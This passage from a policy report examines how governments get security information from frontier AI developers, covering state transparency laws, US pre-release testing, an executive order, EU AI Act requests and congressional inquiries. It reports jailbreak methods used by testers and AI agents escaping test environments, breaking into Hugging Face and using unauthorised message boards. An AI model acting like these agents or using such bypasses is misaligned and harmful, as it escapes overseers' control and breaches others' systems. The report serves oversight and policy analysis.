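Under both laws, a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, but neither sets a penalty for writing a weak one. This arguably rewards vagueness. A company that promises that two people will approve every copy of its weights is in breach after a single exception. A cautious company lawyer would therefore recommend promising "appropriate controls", because an attorney general would struggle to prove that the company had broken that promise.

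The loose language that SaferAI's researchers found gives this objection some support. They also noted that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53 "remains legally unclear". But companies were writing loosely before any law penalised them for precision, so the researchers' findings don't show that the law has made their language looser. Finding out would require comparing the same companies' frameworks from before and after January 2026.

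The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should go further than SB 53 and let agencies set standards and enforce them. It preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections, not just a description of them. The 2026 amendment replaced that version, and the publication duties in the final text contain no such standard. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

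Supporters reply that a state can at least enforce a published promise. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argues that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments and is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A California State Senate press release similarly argued that SB 53 would put all the companies on an equal footing by turning voluntary commitments into law. A legal requirement is an improvement on the White House commitments, which a company could ignore without penalty. Publication also lets outsiders compare frameworks, and a company that says much less about security than its competitors may have to explain why.

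The reply is convincing for specific promises, such as a rule that two people approve each copy, but much weaker for vague ones. The attorney general can enforce even a specific promise only after learning that the company has broken it, which is hard to discover from outside. The penalty is also small. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and far less for the leading developers. Fines for several violations could add up to more, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. A company might worry more about the damage to its reputation from losing such a case than about the fine.

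California's first year has not settled the argument. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the state as still near the beginning of putting SB 53 into practice. It says the results will depend on choices including which companies the policy should cover and how detailed a framework should be. The level of detail matters most here, because a state that accepted general statements would confirm the critics' fears. New York may have a firmer basis for rejecting such statements, because it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and its office can make rules.

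Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and want California to expand outside evaluation of companies' claims and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They note that in the year after the law passed, AI models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Their favourable view of the law's approach carries less weight than an independent one would, because Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report that proposed it. One contributor now works for Anthropic, an adviser works for OpenAI, and another contributor works for the California office that receives reports under the law. The state's first public reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until 2027.

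Lawmakers have begun to require more auditing. In September 2026, California adopted two laws on independent audits of AI systems (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Illinois has a law that resembles SB 53 and requires audits.

An official who finds only "appropriate controls" in a framework can ask the company in writing which controls it means. The ban on false statements extends beyond formal documents, so it probably covers the company's answer, at least where the controls protect against a catastrophic risk. A large developer that knowingly gave a false answer could face a penalty, even if its framework was too vague to enforce.

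## Use voluntary agreements for access before release

Published documents and written answers rely on a company's own account of itself. Governments can instead test models themselves. Since 2024, they have mostly done this through voluntary agreements in which developers let official testers use a model before its public release. Officials have learned a good deal from this testing about what models can do, but much less about how developers protect them.

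### CAISI's agreements since 2024

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements didn't provide for public reporting of the tests.

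The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. Meta was not among them, although SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concluded that every major American frontier lab was now taking part.

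Developers may give models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the tester learns that the refusal works but not whether the model could have written the program. Someone who stole the weights could often train the refusals away, so a version without safeguards is closer to what a thief would have.

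Tests with the safeguards left on show how easily a user could get around them. In earlier work with Anthropic, the center found that testers could get past the model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. SecureWorld reported that Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The total is a poor measure of how thorough they were, since a month of expert probing and a quick run of a standard test could each count as one.

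CAISI also relies on outside help to build its tests. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark (standardised test) from its partnership with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 per cent accurate. The best scored about 67 per cent. Models often identified a question's dangerous use and answered it anyway. An official could use such results to judge how much a model might help someone make a chemical weapon.

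By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. Documents about the agreements mostly use the older name.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, step by step

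President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 creates another channel for access before release, concerned only with cyber capabilities. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and gives NIST, CAISI's parent, a consulting role. The agencies had 60 days to set up the following process:

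1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others.
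3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A final clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

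The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, not to the public. Press accounts often miss this distinction. The public may wait longer, because the section doesn't limit how long partners can have a model to themselves.

The clause on licensing limits only what agencies can do under section 3 and leaves the government's other powers alone. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models ten days after the order and lifted them on 30 June. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days couldn't sue under the order to end it.

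### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies were due to discuss it at the White House the next day.

Most of what is known about the White House framework's content comes from the news site Axios, whose reporting other outlets have relayed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary by tportal. The White House planned to share the criteria for coverage and its methods for assessing cyber capabilities only with developers and researchers who needed them. An official said the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

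The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reports further details from three unnamed sources. They say the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and exempts open-source ones. They also say that models under review are hosted in secure environments and that the company's own employees have limited use of them for the 30 days. If so, the limit on employees could reduce the risk from insiders during that period. But this information is second-hand, and it doesn't fit well with the official's remark, since The Blaze describes the whole framework as classified.

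Later reports have added little. In late August, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Some critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

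### Whether the secrecy is justified

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The argument is that a developer can't tell in advance whether its model will be covered, when the 30 days start, or what happens when they run out. It can't easily contest an unexplained decision, and it knows the government has other ways to cause it trouble. A cautious company will therefore wait for approval, much as it would under a licensing law, although Congress never passed one.

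De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, makes the most detailed version of the criticism. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but objects that the review depends on official discretion. She wants the government to state which kinds of capability trigger a review, set a time limit after which the developer may release the model, and publish how it chooses partners. She also wants it to give developers written reasons and a right of appeal, and to report yearly totals and outcomes. She cites as evidence a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which took place before the framework was finished.

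The case for secrecy may be weakest for the choice of trusted partners. About 100 organisations had early access by August, but no criteria for joining had been published. A bank on the list can repair its systems before criminals get a similar tool, while a competitor off the list can't. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Large companies also had an advantage in seeing the rules, because open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has called for publication of the rules.

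The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

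Defenders reply that the process exists to give the government early warning. A columnist in Semafor argues that a head start on new models could help with both offensive and defensive cyber operations, which a government would want to keep private anyway. For example, if the NSA learned that a new model could break into a common type of router, publishing the finding would alert criminals before the owners could fix their equipment, and might show foreign governments which methods American agencies could use. The columnist also thinks there is not much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

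Test questions are also worth protecting. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without having the general skill. If a government published its benchmark, the scores could soon become meaningless.

These are good reasons for keeping findings and test questions secret, but not for hiding how long a review may last, how the government chooses partners, or how a developer can contest a decision. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long used published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in a key, but a model's hacking skill is hard to know before testing. De Mooy would therefore also publish a simpler screening threshold, such as one based on the computing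 power used in training, though she concedes that developers can find ways to stay below it.

A joint statement of 2 December suggests that governments can describe part of a sensitive finding without giving attackers much help. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA announced that American developers had disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies did not reveal which systems were affected but said they had concluded there was no immediate and widespread threat. It is unclear whether the developers made these disclosures through the framework.

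The charge of unlegislated licensing is therefore partly right. A developer can lawfully decline to take part, which it could not do under a real licensing scheme, but it can't know what the consequences would be. A mandatory law might protect developers better in one respect, by limiting how long a review can delay deployment. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, would require 30-day NSA reviews, with a possible 30-day extension, but would permit deployment if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The voluntary framework has no published guarantee of this kind.

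### The UK AI Security Institute's access

The UK institute also depends on developers' consent. Since 2023 it has built close relationships with the leading labs and routinely tested their models before release. It has about eight times CAISI's budget and has continued to publish general findings, including a report on frontier AI trends in December 2025.

In September 2026 the institute's access became less certain. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model restricted to approved partners, without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before release. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra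 before release.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that Anthropic had announced it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible.

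British testers lose only time if they receive a model after the Americans but before the public, but if they receive it after release, they can no longer warn British organisations in advance. Their greater resources don't prevent this, because access depends on the goodwill of foreign companies and increasingly on the government of the country where those companies are based. Other governments without a leading developer at home would probably be in an even weaker position.

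| | CAISI agreements | Framework under Order 14409 | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials assess | Capabilities and safeguards that matter to national security | Advanced cyber capabilities | Capabilities and safeguards |
| When they get access | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Usually before public release |
| What the public learns | CAISI stopped publishing its reports in 2026 | The White House has kept the framework private | The institute publishes some findings |
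| Whether a developer can refuse | Yes | Yes, under the order | Yes |

### What limited staff and computing power prevent

CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. If an employee costs a hypothetical $250,000 a year with overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

Agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, take more work to test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. If testers check only whether it booked the right flight, they can miss a serious mistake it made along the way, so they have to examine every step. Suppose testers set an agent 200 tasks and run each one ten times, because results vary. If a person needs 15 minutes to read the record of each run, reading them all takes 500 hours, or about a month of full-time work for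 three people. Software can do some of the reading, but someone has to check the software.

Deciding who supplies the computing power is also difficult. If the developer runs the model on its own machines, it can cover the cost, but the testers depend on the developer for capacity, and it may be able to see their queries. If the government runs the model, it needs suitable chips and becomes responsible for protecting the weights. The Congressional Research Service warns that holding sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers.

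Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations and doesn't settle who will pay for the work. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for benchmarking. The NSA may be able to use people and machines that CAISI lacks, but the number it has assigned to this task isn't public.

Unstable leadership makes the shortage worse. In April 2026 the administration hired a CAISI director and removed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director. SecureWorld noted in May that the center also lacked permanent legal standing. Voluntary agreements depend on companies trusting the people they deal with, so frequent changes of director probably do more harm at CAISI than they would at a regulator with legal powers.

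### What access to a model reveals about lab security

Testers need only a way to use the model, so they can evaluate it without anyone examining the lab. More staff or computing power for the same tests wouldn't change this.

The results still help an official decide what to ask next. If a model without safeguards can find and exploit unknown software flaws, a thief would gain a lot by stealing it, so protecting its weights well becomes more urgent. If the model can break out of a restricted network, the developer's test environment needs to be unusually secure.

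The government's access may also come too late. It begins shortly before a developer shares its model with partners, but by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's own testing. The government might never get access to a model that a company doesn't intend to release. Section 3 lets developers consult the government about models still under development, but the company has to start the consultation.

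Section 3's references to cybersecurity and insider risk appear to concern protecting the model while the government has access to it, not the developer's everyday security. The proposed American AI Security Act would add information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, but this would not obviously include the developer's defences against theft. A separate presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI.

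The government addressed lab security more directly in October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for dealing with incidents during training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to restrict agents to approved network connections, prepare ways to stop them quickly, and expect them to find and exploit mistakes in the setup. The agencies are also particularly concerned about the copying of weights. The practices are voluntary, and publishing them doesn't show the government which companies follow them. But officials can ask developers about each one, such as how long it took to shut down every agent in the last drill.

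Private assessors have recently obtained deeper access than CAISI's agreements are known to give. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations could see source code, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and talk to its researchers and engineers, depending on what each assessment needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked this to the White House accord, a voluntary safety pact that OpenAI and five other companies had signed. The assessors are mainly studying whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring would catch them if they didn't, so their work covers containment better than theft. Their access also depends on OpenAI's continued consent.

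CAISI could ask for similar access when it next renegotiates its agreements. A short list of security terms might include the number of copies of the model weights, the findings of the latest penetration test, a named contact in the security team, and prompt notice if an agent escapes a test environment. Companies could refuse, and CAISI has little to offer in return. The NSA has more to offer, including information about attackers and a say in which companies become trusted partners. But if the NSA used that influence to get answers about security without publishing the terms, it would strengthen the complaint that the voluntary process works like a licence.

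## Require answers by law

A developer can refuse a voluntary agreement or sign one that doesn't cover its own security, but some authorities can require answers without its consent. The European Union can now fine a developer that won't answer questions about security. In the United States, Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel answers in particular inquiries, but a 2024 plan for regular reports to the federal government never took effect.

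### The security duty in EU law

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, these are models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. Any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

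The Act doesn't define "adequate". Its introductory recitals mention leaks, theft and unauthorised access, and suggest securing algorithms, servers and data as well as weights. The duty therefore arguably covers training methods, which the two state laws leave out. However, recitals only guide how courts read the binding articles.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter asks each signatory to list the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The list must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers the company expects given what its models can do. The minimum is therefore close to SL3 on RAND's scale. A company whose models would attract foreign intelligence services should list those services too, but the company makes the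 initial judgement about whether they would.

The chapter also lists measures. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, restrict which people and software can reach them, and screen staff. They guard against models copying themselves out or sabotaging the company's work, and commission regular outside reviews. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The register is especially useful to officials because it should show how many copies of the weights exist.

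Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. It still has the duty under Article 55, but has to show in some other way that it complies.

### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 91, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can require a developer to hand over documents and any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The Commission states the purpose of each request and sets a deadline. If the documents aren't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

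The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that the Commission can ask for source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Its access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees, which goes well beyond what CAISI's agreements are known to give. Evaluators who can see the hosting systems could check whether a limit on outgoing data is switched on. The act's list of access types does not mention staff interviews or office searches, so it is better suited to investigating machines than people.

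One provision could weaken security. The Commission can tell a developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This stops the developer from learning the tests, but a lab also uses its logs to notice intruders, so someone who stole an evaluator's password would be harder to detect.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Under Article 101, the same maximum applies to breaking the security duty, ignoring a request, and giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so a developer can't count on a smaller fine by hiding weak security. If a developer doesn't answer, the Commission may send a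 second request before it turns to a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Formal proceedings take longer. The developer gets at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine, and that period restarts when it takes investigative steps. In an emergency, the Commission can act before opening proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market if it provisionally finds a breach.

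The AI Office may have too few people to use these powers fully. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, only 40 of the office's staff were working on AI safety before the powers began, and few of those are likely to be network security specialists.

### The first requests

The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026, a little over three weeks after getting them. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their systems and buildings to stop people or AI from stealing a model. In its requests, the Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release.

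The security questions went to about ten companies, and a separate set about copyright went to about 20, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission did not name the companies at first. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

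OpenAI and Anthropic had already been talking to the Commission. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites officials who said both companies had told them about their agents' summer break-ins before the public knew. Both then voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

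The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models caused them and which took place in Europe. It also asked how the companies had since changed their security practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

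Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had to ask again because the incident reports that the Act requires had not given the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. Governments also can't use legal powers to obtain facts that a developer hasn't discovered, and Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

Both companies replied on 24 November, according to the French technology site KultureGeek in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). If that date is right, the second round took 18 days. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Four months after the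 powers began, the Commission had answers from both companies but had published no finding about how well either protects its models.

### Whether the Act covers tests inside a lab

The break-ins happened during testing, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act doesn't apply to testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. OpenAI's case fits this exclusion fairly well, because the company said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it did not intend to release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

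The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could also argue that an agent that reaches the internet is being tested "in real world conditions", which the exclusion doesn't cover under Article 2. This argument is weaker because the phrase seems to refer to trials that a company plans.

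The argument from Article 55 is convincing for a model that the company later sells, because a duty to manage development risks would mean little if it began only at release. For a model that never goes on sale, the lawyers probably have the better case. The Commission therefore has a sound legal basis for asking how a developer protects the weights of models sold in Europe. But a developer may refuse on legal grounds to answer questions about models kept for internal research, even though a thief might want those most. Models for military use are also outside the Act, as the AI Office's director acknowledged in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

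### Letters and subpoenas from Congress

Any member of the US Congress can write to a company, but the company has no legal duty to reply. House members asked OpenAI for its internal logs of the Hugging Face breach by 24 August 2026. OpenAI provided some of them a week late, according to *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (Mother Jones, 2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

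A letter from the head of a committee or subcommittee carries more weight, because a subpoena may follow. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, announced an investigation in a letter to OpenAI with 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October. He asked why OpenAI had continued testing after seeing signs of rogue behaviour. He also asked for a list of every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. The second request is particularly well designed, because someone could later compare a complete list with other records.

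OpenAI first responded publicly by pointing to the detailed report it had already published, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that Hawley had complained that OpenAI redacted important details about the main model involved. Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models' risks. Sharing information with these agencies may suit technical material better, since they have specialists who can interpret it.

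If a company ignores a letter, a committee can issue a subpoena, which legally requires documents or testimony. Each committee's rules determine whether the chair can do this alone. Enforcing a subpoena against a company that resists is slow. The Senate can vote to ask a federal court for an order, or either chamber can vote to refer the matter to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute for contempt of Congress. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the head of Backpage, a classified-advertising site. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce the subpoena in March 2016 and won a court order that August. The process took ten months, during which a frontier developer might release several models.

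Lying is riskier for a company than staying silent. Knowingly making a materially false statement in an authorised committee investigation, even in answer to a letter, is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A company that replies therefore has good reason to be accurate, but it can still leave questions unanswered until it receives a subpoena.

Congress can also hold hearings, where legislators can immediately follow up on vague answers. Committees can hear details of a lab's defences in private, but they largely decide what to publish.

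### The Federal Trade Commission

An FTC official confirmed in September 2026 that the agency was conducting an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and has long brought cases against companies that promised customers better data security than they provided. A developer that exaggerated its protections could face a similar case. The agency is less suited to asking about theft by a foreign state when the theft doesn't directly harm consumers.

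The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has two main ways to compel answers. One is Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to file reports for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to describe investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. It published a staff report a year later. The companies' individual answers normally stay confidential.

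The FTC uses a civil investigative demand to investigate a possible violation. The company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court. A company that ignores a section 6(b) order can face penalties of several hundred dollars a day after a formal notice, an amount that would hardly matter to a large developer. Disobeying a court order is much more serious because the court can punish the company for contempt.

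### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

Congress and the FTC mostly ask about security after something has gone wrong. In 2024 the US government came close to asking in advance. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers on their most powerful models, including how they protected the weights and the training process. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence.

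In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this routine. Each quarter, a company would have had to tell the bureau if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's physical and digital security and its test results, and the company would have had 30 days to reply. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

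President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the department never adopted the rule. If it had, officials would probably have had comparable answers from each major developer by the summer of 2026, including what each had said about its security before the agents escaped.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) saw such reports as a first step towards stricter requirements, perhaps based on RAND's levels. He also proposed that developers that refused oversight would lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. This would be a stronger penalty than the Defense Production Act's for refusing to answer a survey, which is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

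### The powers compared

| Power | Who can use it | How long it takes | What a refusal costs | Whether the answer becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU request for information | European Commission | Each request sets a deadline; the second 2026 round reportedly took 18 days | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Generally not |
| EU model evaluation | European Commission, with outside experts if it chooses | The decision sets a deadline | The same | Trade secrets generally stay private |
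| Letter from Congress | Any member | The writer suggests a date | Nothing directly | If either side publishes it |
| Subpoena from Congress | A committee or subcommittee, under its rules | Ten months to a court order in the Backpage case | A court order, or prosecution for contempt | The committee decides |
| FTC section 6(b) order | The FTC | A year from orders to report in 2024–25 | Daily penalties, then a court order | Usually only a summary report |
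| Commerce survey (proposed in 2024, never adopted) | Commerce Department | Quarterly notices, then 30 days for answers | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Normally not |

### How a compelled answer can go wrong

A company that is legally required to answer questions will usually have its lawyers answer only what was asked. Suppose an authority asks for "all incidents in which model weights left the company's systems". If an intruder had reached the weight store but left no proof of copying anything, the company could truthfully answer "none". The authority would learn more by asking about every occasion on which an unauthorised person or model could have read or copied the weights, when it began, and how the company found out. The EU's penalty for incomplete answers doesn't solve this, because "none" is a complete answer to the first question.

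The assessment Hawley cited, by the research organisation METR, also covered mainly the period from 7 to 13 July. According to MeriTalk, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. An official who relied on the assessment for a full history would have missed both.

Companies can withhold the most useful document by claiming legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. After a breach, they often have their law firm hire the technical investigators and then argue that the investigators' report is privileged. But in 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give such a report to customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report anyway. Congressional committees have long claimed that they can override the privilege, but the Supreme Court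 suggested in 2020 that people who receive their subpoenas keep it. Officials can often avoid the dispute by asking for logs, access lists and repair records that engineers made in their normal work. Requiring the company to list every document it withholds, with the reason, also helps.

Requiring answers by law may also make companies less open. OpenAI let METR's researchers in for six days, and Hawley then used their findings to justify his investigation. Other developers might decide it is safer to keep outsiders away or to write less down. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened, and OpenAI might have faced an investigation anyway, since the breach was already public.

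The risk is greatest where disclosure is voluntary and draws attention that a developer could have avoided by staying silent. In August, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent requests to every provider because it was already in close contact with some, which gave developers some reason to keep talking. An authority could go further by promising more lenient treatment to developers that report problems promptly and in full, while keeping its power to fine those that conceal them.

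## Protect what the developer hands over

A developer's full answers to an official's questions would also help a thief. An authority needs to know how many copies of the weights exist, who can make them and which problems found in testing remain unfixed, but a foreign intelligence service might spend months trying to learn the same facts. Developers therefore have good reason to withhold some of these facts, though they can also give that reason when their real motive is to avoid embarrassment.

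### Four reasons for keeping a fact secret

A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it. Training methods are often trade secrets, but most facts about security are not, since a rival gains little from learning that a lab requires two people to approve each copy of the weights. Some facts about internal work are more revealing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the share of computing power a lab gives to its internal models could show competitors its research strategy. Governments should protect real trade secrets, because publishing them would rarely help anyone judge a lab's security.

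Facts that would help an attacker deserve the most protection, but there are fewer of them than developers may claim. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs stated the principle that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By the same reasoning, a developer is poorly protected if its security depends on nobody knowing its general design. Unrepaired flaws and the names of employees whom a spy might bribe still need to be secret, but a flaw is much less useful to an attacker once the developer repairs it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details.

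Developers' legal exposure is a reason to give partial protection to what they disclose. A lab that admits it has known since March that contractors' accounts were staying open gives evidence to regulators, shareholders and customers who might sue. A government can reasonably promise not to use a voluntary admission as evidence. But it shouldn't excuse the conduct, or a company could escape any penalty by confessing first.

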